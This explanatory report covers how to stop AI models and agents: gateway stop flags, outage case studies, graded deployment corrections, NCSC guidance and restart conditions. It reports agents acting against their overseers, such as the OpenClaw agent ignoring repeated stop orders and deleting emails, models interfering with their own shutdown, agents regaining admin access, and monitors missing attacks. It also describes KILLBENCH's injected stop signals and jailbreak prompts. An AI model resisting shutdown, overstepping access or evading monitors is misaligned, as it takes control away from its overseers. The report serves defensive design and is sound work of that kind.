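        last_read = started

for each request:
    if flag == STOP:
        refuse
    else if now - last_read > max_age[request.function]:
        refuse               # the setting is too old to trust
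    else:
        send the request to the model
```

The worst case occurs when somebody orders a stop just after a gateway has read the flag. The gateway then waits a full refresh interval before it reads again, and the reading itself can take two seconds. If the order also needs five seconds to reach the copy of the store in the gateway's region, the longest delay is:

regional delay + refresh interval + read time = 5 + 10 + 2 = 17 seconds

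A shorter interval reduces the delay but puts more load on the store. The table assumes 2,000 gateways that together receive 500 requests a second.

| Refresh interval | Longest delay | Requests that may still get through | Reads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 12 seconds | 6,000 | 400 |
| 10 seconds | 17 seconds | 8,500 | 200 |
| 1 minute | 67 seconds | 33,500 | 33 |
| 5 minutes | 307 seconds | 153,500 | 7 |

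The flag in this program stops only new requests. If the model has just begun an answer that takes two minutes, the user could still be receiving text 137 seconds after the stop order. To prevent this, the gateway has to keep checking the flag while it passes the answer on. The flag also cannot stop internal jobs that send requests straight to the model's servers.

### Google's red button

When much of Google's cloud service failed on 12 June 2025, Google had a switch prepared but took about 40 minutes to use it. The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks that each request has permission and is within the customer's quota. Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

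On 29 May, Google had begun adding a new quota check to Service Control, one region at a time. The code would crash on a blank field, but it ran only after a certain kind of policy change, so the staged release did not expose the fault. The check had a "red button" to turn it off in an emergency, but no feature flag, which would have kept it off at first and let engineers turn it on gradually, starting with Google's own projects. Two weeks later, a policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed in every region and kept crashing each time it restarted.

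| Time (Pacific, approximate) | Minutes from start | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:45 | 0 | The faulty policy enters the database and spreads |
| 10:47 | 2 | Engineers are investigating |
| 10:55 | 10 | They know the cause and are preparing the red button |
| 11:10 | 25 | The red button is ready |
| 11:25 | 40 | It has reached every region, and the smaller ones start to recover |
| 11:45 | 60 | Google posts its first public notice |
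| 13:25 | 160 | The large us-central1 region has recovered |

Google took 10 minutes to find the cause and another 30 to apply the switch. A faster switch would therefore have removed most of Google's delay, although it saved very little time in the shop's time budget. If the red button had been ready to use and had spread as quickly as the faulty policy, the crashes could have ended after little more than 10 minutes. When many copies of Service Control restarted together in us-central1, they overloaded the database they depended on, so engineers had to slow the restarts.

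The outage also disabled tools that people needed to respond to it. Google's status page was down, which delayed the first notice, and some customers lost monitoring systems they ran on Google Cloud. Ventrata opened an investigation 42 minutes after the outage began and took another 18 minutes to identify Google as the cause.

A kill switch can fail in the same way if it depends on the system it is meant to stop. The operator should list everything the engineer on duty needs in order to use the switch, including the login page, the network and the store that holds the flag. Each has to keep working when the model service is down or misbehaving. If the company's emergency tools use an AI assistant, the assistant should not run on the model the company may have to stop.

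A backup control helps only if it does not share the main control's fault. In October 2026, a cable failure cut the power to a Google data centre in Britain while its second supply line was disconnected for repairs. Google Cloud reports that the main and standby controllers ran identical logic and read the same sensors. The sensors detected voltage on the disconnected line, so neither controller started the generators. Staff then tried to switch the supply remotely, but the command went through the same control system, which blocked it because of the same reading. The batteries ran out before staff could connect another supply.

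### When the gateway cannot read the flag

After the June outage, Google promised to make Service Control "fail open", so that requests go through when one of its checks breaks. That makes sense for a quota, since at worst some customers use more than their share. The choice is harder for a stop flag, because a gateway that fails open may keep serving a model that somebody has ordered stopped, while one that fails closed will block every request whenever the flag store has a fault.

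Suppose the store is unreachable for 0.1 percent of the year, or nearly nine hours, and the vendor has a stop in force for ten hours a year. If outages and stops are unrelated, they overlap for about 36 seconds a year. Failing open then allows 36 seconds of unwanted operation, while failing closed interrupts service for nearly nine hours. But outages and stops may well be related, because the incident that calls for a stop may also break the store, and an attacker who knows that the gateway fails open has a reason to attack the store first. If the store is unreachable for a tenth of the time that stops are in force, the overlap grows to an hour.

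Blocking requests when a safety filter fails visibly disrupts service. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change disrupted the safety filter that serves all Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI platform. Google Cloud's monitoring alerted engineers after 17 minutes, and they restored the old configuration and added capacity. Customers saw increased errors for one hour and 58 minutes. Google does not describe this as a deliberate decision to fail closed, but the filter's failure left affected customers without answers.

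In the pseudocode, `max_age` sets how long a gateway may rely on an old setting, and a company can choose a different value for each function.

| Function | Longest use of an old setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about products | 1 hour | Wrong answers rarely do much harm |
| Paying refunds | 60 seconds | A clerk can take over |
| Running code in a security test | 15 seconds | A pause costs little and an escape could cost a lot |

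Even if the store fails just as somebody orders a stop, refunds end within 65 seconds, including the regional delay. The limit for security tests cannot be much shorter than 15 seconds, because up to 12 seconds normally pass between the start of one read and the end of the next.

### How quickly a setting should spread

Google's faulty policy did so much damage because it reached every region at once. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had two similar outages in 2025. One, on 18 November, began when a database change doubled the size of a file used to detect bots. The file spread across Cloudflare's network and disrupted its core traffic (Cloudflare, 2025).

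The second outage, on 5 December, began when engineers disabled an internal testing tool they no longer needed. They used a configuration system that, according to Cloudflare, reaches every server within seconds and has no gradual rollout. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* (2025) traces the failure to a seven-year-old bug in the code that handled the kill switch. The program correctly skipped the disabled rule, but a later step tried to use the rule's result and crashed because there was none. A kill switch that engineers have never used in a given situation may therefore cause an outage.

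Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are often useful but rarely necessary. It has since built Snapstone, which by default releases settings gradually, monitors the network's health and reverses harmful changes automatically. Cloudflare says teams can also use it for control flags like the one involved in December. In 2026 Cloudflare finished this work and revised its emergency "break glass" procedures.

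Gradual release suits most settings but would delay an emergency stop. It also leaves regions with different settings for a while. Google plans to spread its policy data gradually too, and Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, asks what new problems that might bring. During a gradual stop, if the vendor has stopped the model in Europe but not yet in America, automatic routing may send European requests to America.

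The vendor can avoid much of this by keeping a separate fast path for a few stop settings that it has already tried on the live service. All other settings, including the one that turns a function back on, can roll out gradually.

### How a rollback made Knight Capital's losses worse

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of an automated trading system and made the problem worse by removing its newest code. Like many model services, the system ran on several servers and depended on a flag, though it was not AI. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigation, describes the incident in detail.

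Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and did not test the function again. In July 2012 it wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated the old function. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work.

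When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the same flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too. If the orders were spread evenly across all eight servers, this could have multiplied the rate of bad orders by eight.

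In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades and lost more than $460 million. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

The rollback failed because Knight restored the old code without restoring the old meaning of the flag. An AI service has more parts that need to match. An older model may misread a prompt written for the new one, or call a tool whose input format has since changed. The vendor should therefore save the model, prompt, tool definitions and settings of each release together, and test the whole set before relying on it for a rollback.

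Knight could have limited its losses by disconnecting the router from the market, even without understanding the fault. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it. The staff searched for the cause while the router kept sending orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which SEC (2013) describes as the agency's first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

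### Halting all inference

Operators can halt all inference, including requests that bypass the gateway, by ending every running copy of the model. This is the equivalent of disconnecting the router, and it is the right choice when serious harm is continuing and nobody knows which version or function is causing it.

Ending the processes may not be enough, because the software that manages large services usually restarts any copy that stops. The operator has to set the number of copies to zero in every region, and do the same for internal jobs and test servers. Halting only one region can overload the others. When the British data centre lost power, redirected work overloaded neighbouring zones and caused errors there too.

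### Graded responses

A full halt also cuts off everyone who uses the model harmlessly, so companies have reason to delay it. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed that developers prepare a range of smaller measures, which it sorted into five groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Users | Block an account, or keep access only for approved users |
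| Rates | Limit prompts per hour, or the number of users or applications |
| Capabilities and features | Filter outputs, shorten the model's working memory, limit how far it can act alone |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or restrict the tools the model can use |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review |

Many of these measures were already known. O'Brien and colleagues drew heavily on a list by Shevlane and colleagues from earlier in 2023, and they note that OpenAI had already blocked users in Italy and withdrawn an inaccurate text detector. Their main contribution was a plan that combines the measures with triggers, people authorised to decide and fallbacks for customers. A company can use several measures together and does not have to try the mildest first.

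Two of their invented scenarios show when a partial measure is enough. In the first, a company raises its limit on prompts per hour, and people use agents built on its model to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers. In the second, attackers use a leaked model to get round another company's filters faster than it can repair them. That company considers keeping its approved customers connected but decides the attackers could break into those accounts, so it withdraws the model from everyone.

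In a third scenario, whether an automatic trigger works depends on how the failure rate is calculated. A model begins to give irrelevant answers to about 15 percent of requests. The company has a rule that suspends access for all but essential users when unsatisfactory responses reach 3 percent. But people see only about one in ten of the bad answers, because the rest go straight into other programs. Complaints can therefore reach only 1.5 percent of all requests, and a rule based on that rate would not take effect until the fault doubled. A rule based on complaints as a share of the answers people see could take effect almost immediately.

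The main argument for graded responses is that a company will act sooner if it has less to lose by acting. But a company that wants to avoid a shutdown can keep choosing smaller measures after they have stopped working. O'Brien and colleagues expect reluctance to grow as more customers come to depend on a model. Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many people had built anything on it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest writing the right to restrict access into customer contracts, along with exceptions to any guarantee of uninterrupted service. Their proposal does not cover open-weight models.

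The idea appears more in later proposals than in binding rules. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends the same measures, but it refers to *Deployment Corrections* as its authors' own report, so it is weak evidence of wider support. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, adopts the term and would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which includes disabling a capability and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. These measures would apply once there was evidence of a credible risk, even before an incident.

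Companies use similar measures, though not necessarily because of the paper. For example, the classifiers in Anthropic's Fable 5 restricted the model's capabilities. But Anthropic had no restriction on users that matched the government's June order, so its only option was shutdown, the last group of measures.

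## Stopping agents that are already acting

Halting all inference prevents an agent from making new decisions, but work it has already started can continue. An agent acts through software between the model and its tools, which Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls a harness. By the time somebody halts the model, the agent may have used the harness to start other programs, schedule jobs and copy passwords.

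### What can outlive the model

If the vendor shuts down the model behind the shop's refund agent at 2:00 p.m., any of the following could still be active at 2:05.

| What remains | What the refund agent may have left | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Subprocess | A script working through a list of 400 refunds | Ending the script and anything it started |
| Scheduled job | An instruction to retry failed refunds every night at one | Deleting the entry from the scheduler |
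| Queued tasks | 60 payment requests waiting for the payment system | Pausing the queue |
| Another agent | An agent on a different vendor's model, asked to contact customers | Stopping that agent separately |
| Valid credential | A key to the payment account, copied into a file | Revoking the key at the payment company |

The script and the nightly job are ordinary code and don't need the model. Ending the agent's process may not stop them either, because many operating systems let a program keep running after the program that started it has ended. Running the agent in a container lets the operator stop everything inside it at once.

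Credentials can also keep working after somebody has cancelled them. Software often accesses an account with a token, a string of characters that works as a temporary key. Some services check with the issuer each time they receive a token, but others check only that it is genuine and has not expired, so they accept a cancelled token until it expires. NHIMG's *What should teams do when AI agent access needs to be cut* warns that, for this reason, stored tokens can outlast the operator's decision to cut access. If a leftover script uses a one-hour token issued five minutes before the stop, it can keep running for another 55 minutes. If it makes one wrong $50 refund a minute, the shop loses $2,750. A five-minute token would limit the loss to $250.

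Agents can also keep each other running after their work should have ended. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) retells an account of four research agents that ran for eleven days while two of them exchanged messages thousands of times a day. Every health check passed, and nobody noticed the problem until the bill reached $47,000. The account is second-hand, but the problem is plausible because a health check detects whether a program is working and can't show that it should have stopped.

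### The OpenClaw case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, tried to stop OpenClaw, an agent running on her Mac mini, by telling it to stop. She had connected it to her email and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limited working memory. Yue says her instruction to wait was lost in the process.

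A screenshot reproduced by Willison (2026) shows Yue asking the agent at 6:00 in the evening what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as telling the agent afterwards that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

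Accounts differ on how many of Summer Yue's emails the OpenClaw agent deleted. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the number in the hundreds, while the entry under AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* says the agent "attempted" to delete them. Yue's messages suggest it did delete some. Almost all the public evidence comes from her posts and screenshots.

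Compaction explains why the agent started without permission, but not why three orders to stop had no effect. The harness may have held the messages until the current series of commands finished, or the model may have received them and carried on. A stop typed into the conversation works only if the harness delivers it promptly and the model obeys it, and an operator who needs to stop an agent usually has reason to doubt that both will happen.

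### Putting the control out of reach

An out-of-band control reaches an AI system by a path that the system can neither use nor change. Killing the processes on the Mac mini was effectively an out-of-band control, because the command did not pass through the model, but Yue had to be at the computer to do it. Many email providers let users withdraw a connected program's access on a settings page, which also works from a phone. This would have left the agent running but blocked it from the mailbox once the withdrawal took effect.

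Hemingway's first experiment tests an out-of-band control on a simulated agent that never stops on its own. The control is a stop flag that the harness checks before each action and that the agent cannot write to. His sample code reads the flag from an environment variable, a setting that a program receives when it starts. This works for a demonstration, but a running program normally keeps its original copy, so changing the setting elsewhere would not stop it. For real use, Hemingway recommends keeping the flag in an external store. Even then, the harness checks the flag only between actions, so a script the agent has already started, such as one that pays 400 refunds, will keep running.

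Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so the stop control must lie outside the agent's permissions, even if the agent has obeyed every order so far. The operator should consider what an agent could gain access to as well as what it has been given. If a stop flag had been stored on the internal server that OpenAI's agents took over in July, they could have accessed it. An agent that can read an engineer's email might be able to reset the engineer's password for the emergency console and switch itself back on.

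### The British guidance

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents of this sort. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace this interim advice. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Because stopping the AI process may not be enough, the NCSC says organisations should also be able to quickly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its communication with the model.

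Cutting off the refund agent's access to its model prevents new decisions, but its script can keep sending payments. Cutting off the network stops the script from reaching the payment company, but an agent whose model runs on the same machine could still delete local files.

Much of the advice concerns preparation that makes a later stop easier. Each agent should have its own identity, only the permissions it needs and credentials that expire as soon as is practical. If the refund agent used an employee's login, revoking it would also lock out the employee, giving the shop a reason to hesitate. The NCSC also suggests a proxy, a program between the agent and the outside service that adds the credential to each request. The agent never holds the credential, so it cannot copy it, and the shop can withdraw access in one place.

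For networks, the NCSC recommends blocking all connections by default and allowing only those the task requires. It sets out four levels of network access, from unrestricted to no outside access, with the model running locally. It also recommends separating the agent, its supporting systems and the model service where possible. An operator can then disconnect one without taking down the others.

The NCSC warns that important instructions may disappear during compaction, as Yue's did, and suggests repeating them, but tells organisations not to rely on prompts alone. It also suggests running the first experiments during office hours and extending them to nights and weekends only once the controls have proved effective. Its earlier advice, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, was to decide before deployment who can stop an agent.

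The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with other agencies, is stricter and recommends agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On that advice, the shop probably should not let an agent pay refunds. It could let the agent prepare each refund and have a clerk approve it, which would remove most of the need for an emergency stop.

### A sequence for stopping an agent

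NHIMG, a trade publication on the identities that software uses, advises teams to end the agent's session, revoke its authorisation and remove the connection that allowed it to act. The sequence below combines those steps with the NCSC's measures.

| Step | For the refund agent | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Block new tasks | Refuse new requests; pause the queue and the scheduler | Otherwise new work replaces whatever the later steps end |
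| 2. Suspend tool access | Switch off the refund tool at the gateway | One setting can prevent most of the harm within seconds |
| 3. Revoke credentials | Cancel the agent's keys and sessions at the payment company | A copied key may work without the gateway |
| 4. Cut network paths | Block the container's connections, including the one to the model | This also blocks keys and connections the shop does not know about |
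| 5. End processes | Stop the container and everything in it | A copy that restarts now has no access |
| 6. Search for remaining activity | Check schedulers, queues, other machines, new accounts and other agents | The agent may have left work outside the container |
| 7. Verify silence from outside | Look for new refunds in the payment company's records | The agent's own logs may be incomplete or false |

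Ending the processes comes fifth because, if the credentials still work, a copy that restarts automatically can continue where the old one stopped. Yue was right to end the processes first because the agent ran on one computer, she was standing in front of it, and she could lose more emails every second.

The steps are numbered in the order they should be started, and nobody should wait for one to finish before starting the next. Revoking credentials can take a while, so a second person can cut the network in the meantime. Before cutting it, the shop needs a separate management connection to the machine. Otherwise the shop may lock itself out while the script is still running.

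Large groups of agents need a control that works on all of them at once. If each of the roughly 700 agents in the July attack had held three credentials, and an engineer had needed ten seconds to revoke each one, revoking them all would have taken nearly six hours. In IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends making an inventory of all agents and dividing them into small groups that existing cloud controls can manage. The operator can still give every agent its own identity and stop one agent or its whole group with a single command.

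The search in step 6 should cover everything the agent could reach, because the agent may have created an account or key that nobody has listed. It should also cover files, such as the leftover material that helped OpenAI's agents regain administrator access on 19 July.

### How long to watch

A quiet hour does not prove that everything has stopped. If a leftover program acts at random and *r* times an hour on average, the chance of seeing nothing from it in *t* hours is:

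P(silence) = e^(−rt)

A program that acts every 20 minutes on average has about a 5 percent chance of staying inactive for an hour, so an hour without activity is reasonable evidence that it has gone. If it acts only once a day on average, that chance rises to about 96 percent, and the shop would need to watch for three days to get the same assurance. The formula doesn't apply to a nightly job, so the shop should watch until after one in the morning, even if it believes it has deleted the job.

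The payment company's refused requests are worth checking as well as its completed ones. If a request uses a key that the shop cancelled yesterday, either a leftover program is still running or somebody else has a copy of the key. A log of successful payments would not show that request. Revoking credentials before ending processes therefore also helps the shop find programs it has missed, because they may still try to use those credentials.

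### Who controls each level

The shop cannot take all of these measures alone, because different organisations control different levels of intervention, from chips to software. Feldgoise and colleagues intend their levels only as a rough map, which for this shop might look as follows.

| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and tools | Revoke the refund key | Close the payment account | The shop or the payment company |
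| Model service | Refuse the shop's requests | Take the model offline | The vendor |
| Network | Block one address | Disconnect all the shop's servers | The shop or its cloud company |
| Chips and data centre | Disconnect one chip | Cut power to the building | The cloud company |

Actions near the top of the table are usually more precise and affect fewer uninvolved people. A shared chip may serve many customers, and the shop might not know which chips run its vendor's model. Stopping an escaped agent may require several owners to act at once, so an operator should have their emergency contact numbers in advance.

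Some proposals would build the control into the chip. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 plan from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that run only with a valid licence. Withdrawing the licence would cut off an AI system's computing power. Versions of the technology exist, but they would need hardening against determined attackers, and countries would have to agree to put it in every advanced chip. It might eventually help against a large model that has escaped its developer, but it would not stop the refund script, which runs on an ordinary processor.

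### Commercial kill switches

Several companies began selling agent controls in 2026. CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November and says it can terminate an agent, prevent it from restarting and cut its network access. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* reports that the product stops agents at the gateway first and that termination on the computer itself will follow "soon". Nvidia's platform, launched in September, combines OpenShell, software that limits what an agent can reach, with Sentry, a monitor on a separate processor. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* repeats Nvidia's claim that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. In the Associated Press' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026), an Nvidia executive claimed that the platform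 could have stopped the Hugging Face breach. The launch reports cite no independent tests of these vendors' claims.

In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga objects that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop, and in time. Figures from Anthropic support him, because they show that monitoring can miss attacks, and Sentry's millisecond speed matters little for those. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of them in every run and caught only eight every time.

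### When the agent belongs to somebody else

The owner of a website under attack from a stranger's agent cannot revoke the agent's model access or end its processes. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park tested whether text on a web page could make such an agent stop. They call this an external kill switch, a mechanism that halts an agent through its surroundings, without access to the model or the servers that run it. It uses the same weakness as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page to redirect someone else's agent. Like Yue's attempt, it works only if the agent reads the message and obeys.

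Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, contains 550 prompts for harmful web tasks such as harassment, collecting personal data and scanning a site for weaknesses. Each prompt uses one of ten known techniques for getting round a model's refusals. The researchers placed a stop signal in the second page the agent visited and recorded whether it halted at once, halted later or carried on to the end. They built four kinds of agent:

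- a standard one that reads text;
- one that also reads images;
- one whose operator has told it to ignore stop signals in web pages;
- one running on a model altered to remove its refusals.

The first three ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6, and the last on a modified Qwen3.5, which makes 13 combinations.

The comparison covered four signals. The first was a direct command to halt, written like a prompt injection. The second was a legal notice citing computer-misuse laws. The third was a string of characters optimised by computer to provoke a refusal. The fourth, AutoGuard, was hidden text chosen by an automated search to lead the model to conclude that its task was illegitimate.

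Some agents refused the task before they saw any signal, so the main measure leaves those out:

halt rate = runs halted at the signal ÷ (all runs − runs refused earlier)

If 20 of 100 runs end in an early refusal and 60 halt at the signal, the halt rate is 60 ÷ 80, or 75 percent. Lee and colleagues also ran 250 harmless tasks on GPT-5.2 to see whether the signals stopped legitimate agents.

| Signal | Average halt rate, malicious agents | Harmless tasks completed |
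|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Direct command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

Halt rates varied widely by model and signal. AutoGuard halted 98 percent of runs by the image-reading agent on Grok-4.3. Averaged over all the signals, the halt rate was 46 percent for GPT-5.2 and only 9 percent for Gemma4. The legal notice halted the altered model in 0.16 percent of runs, compared with 39 percent for AutoGuard.

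Defenders should probably plan for an agent whose operator has told it to ignore stop signals, because an attacker can add that instruction in a minute. AutoGuard's halt rate was 56.8 percent on the standard agent but 16.4 percent on the agent with that instruction. The halt rate for the direct command fell from 62.9 percent to 7.7 percent.

The harm to legitimate users is at least as serious. Suppose 100,000 agents visit a site, each with one task, and 100 of them are malicious. If they all behave like the GPT-5.2 agents in the tests, AutoGuard halts about 50 malicious agents and prevents roughly 56,600 harmless tasks from succeeding, which is more than 1,100 lost tasks for each malicious agent halted. Lee and colleagues suggest placing the signal only on pages where harm concentrates, such as account settings, payments and bulk downloads. Fewer harmless agents would then encounter the signal,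 but the effect on those that did would be the same.

Real halt rates are likely to be lower than these, because the researchers made sure that every agent that reached the second page received the signal, whereas a real agent might skip the page or drop the text. They ran each combination only once and tested only web agents. They recorded whether an agent halted but not whether it had done harm, and they did not compare the signals with other external controls, such as blocking a connection.

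For most site owners, those other controls are a better first choice because they don't depend on the agent's cooperation. An owner can close the account an agent uses, limit how many records one visitor may download, replace stolen credentials and block the addresses the traffic comes from. Hugging Face ended the July attack on its own systems by locking the agents out, before it knew whose they were.

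## Reaching a safe state and deciding to restart

Locking out an agent ends its access, but it may leave a job half done or customers waiting for money. A system is in a safe state when neither it nor anything that depends on it causes further harm. The operator has to define that state before deployment, because an engineer has no time during an emergency to work out what the bank, the warehouse and the customers need.

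### Three definitions

| | Chatbot | Payment agent | Driverless vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe state | No new answers; users see a fixed message and a way to reach a person | No new payments; staff know what happened to every earlier one | Parked out of traffic, with passengers able to get out |
| Danger of an abrupt stop | A user acts on half an answer or loses contact in a crisis | Money leaves one account and never reaches the other | The vehicle blocks a junction or an ambulance |
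| Fallback | Human staff | Clerks | Remote staff and recovery drivers |
| Check from outside | A test account receives the fixed message | The payment company's records | Each vehicle's position and cameras |

Stopping a chatbot can cut off an answer after the dose of a medicine but before the warning, even though a chatbot looks like the easiest of the three to stop. The program that displays the answer should remove the fragment or mark it as incomplete. Someone who has just mentioned suicide needs to see a crisis line's number instead of an error page, and the software that shows the number must work without the model.

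A vehicle usually needs what machine builders call a category 1 stop, a controlled halt before the power goes off. It also needs somewhere to halt. A side street is often suitable, but on a motorway the vehicle may have to drive to the next exit, unless a fault makes continuing more dangerous than blocking a lane.

### Two hundred refunds

An in-flight action is one the system began before the stop and has not completed. The operator can let it finish, cancel it, or compensate for it with a second action that offsets the first. Finishing is best when a partly completed action is worse than a completed one or none at all, as when money has left one account and not yet arrived in another. Cancelling works only while the action has had no effect. Some actions, such as sending an email that reveals a customer's address, cannot be cancelled or fully compensated for.

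Suppose the shop stops its refund agent at 2:00 p.m., after the agent has sent the payment company 200 instructions to refund $50 each. Of these, 150 are wrong, but nobody knows yet which ones. The payment company's records show only the status of each instruction.

| Status at 2:00 p.m. | Instructions | Of which wrong | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending | 60 | 45 | Have all 60 held, cancel the wrong ones and release the rest |
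| Completed, still reversible | 85 | 65 | Check each one and reverse the wrong ones before the deadline |
| Completed and final | 45 | 35 | Ask the customers to repay, or accept the loss |
| Unknown | 10 | 5 | Find out the status of each, then treat it accordingly |

The pending refunds come first because they will soon be completed. If the payment company sends them at 4:00 and a clerk needs two minutes to check each, one clerk can only just finish all 60 in time. A hold removes that deadline but delays payment to the 15 customers who are owed refunds. Cancelling the 45 wrong refunds saves $2,250.

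Reversing the 65 wrong refunds in the next group recovers up to $3,250. A hurried manager might reverse all 85 refunds, which would take $1,000 from 20 customers who are entitled to it. Some customers may have already spent the money, so reversing a refund without notice could overdraw their accounts. Another $1,750 can be recovered only if customers return it.

An employee who assumes that the ten refund instructions whose outcome is unknown failed, and sends them again, may pay some customers twice. If the agent gives every refund a unique reference number, the payment company can look up each one and recognise a repeat.

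Payment services differ in what they can hold or reverse, and for how long, so the shop should check what its own service can do before it deploys the agent. If the service cannot reverse anything, the shop can hold every refund for an hour before sending it, though honest customers would also wait the extra hour. If the agent issued one wrong refund a minute, the shop could still cancel about 60 of them whenever somebody ordered a stop.

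### Who does the work meanwhile

Manual fallback often fails because there are too few people to do the work. A clerk who needs five minutes for each refund can pay 96 in an eight-hour day. If the agent normally pays 600 a day, two clerks would fall behind by 408 a day, and the shop would need seven to keep up. The shop should therefore decide in advance which refunds can wait.

An older model can handle the workload, but switching back to it helps only if the newer model introduced the fault. The shop's agent misread a new returns policy, and the older model might misread it too.

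Other services may depend on the halted one in ways nobody planned. If a warehouse puts returned goods back on sale only after the agent confirms a refund, stopping the agent gradually runs down the stock on sale. The most dangerous dependent service is one that treats no answer as approval. For each dependent service, the operator has to choose whether it waits, uses the last known answer or hands the decision to a person.

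### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights failed, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped where they were. Some halted in the middle of junctions, forcing other drivers to swerve round them (Fortune, 2025).

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car can also ask remote staff to confirm that it has chosen the safest action. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the staff advise the car and do not take control of it. In a statement of 23 December, quoted by Smart Cities Dive (2025), Waymo admitted that these requests had overwhelmed its ability to respond.

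Waiting for remote advice is a reasonable precaution for one car at one junction, but it fails when a single event makes a whole fleet stop and ask for help at once. For example, ten remote staff who each answer two requests a minute can handle 20 a minute, which is ample if five arrive. If a power cut raises that to 30, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait 15 minutes, probably in the road.

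Waymo suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park, so that it could bring them back to depots in waves. Parking at the roadside was closer to a safe state than stopping in a junction, and returning the cars in waves kept them from all joining traffic at once.

Waymo says its cars "successfully" handled 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). That suggests the basic design often worked, but the figure is Waymo's own and comes without a count of failures. Waymo responded with a software update that lets the cars cross such junctions "more decisively". Fewer cars should get stuck, but each will rely more on its own software at a crowded junction with no working lights.

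Waymo resumed service on Sunday evening, two days before it announced the update, according to a second Fortune report (2025). Since the fix was not yet public, the restart probably depended on conditions in the city improving. Better conditions can be a sound reason to restart, as long as the operator will stop again if the lights go out before the fix is ready.

### Conditions for a restart

The shop might set these conditions for restarting its refund agent.

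| Condition | Evidence the shop wants |
|---|---|
| Cause understood | Engineers can make the old agent repeat the mistake on demand |
| Fix tested | The new agent decides the 200 old cases correctly, and others that nobody used to make the fix |
| Independent review | Somebody in finance who did not work on the fix checks the results and may refuse |
| Staged return | A clerk approves the first 300 refunds; the agent then handles a tenth alone, and later all |
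| Closer monitoring | A clerk checks a random 100 refunds a day for a month |
| Condition for stopping again | Three wrong refunds in one day's sample |

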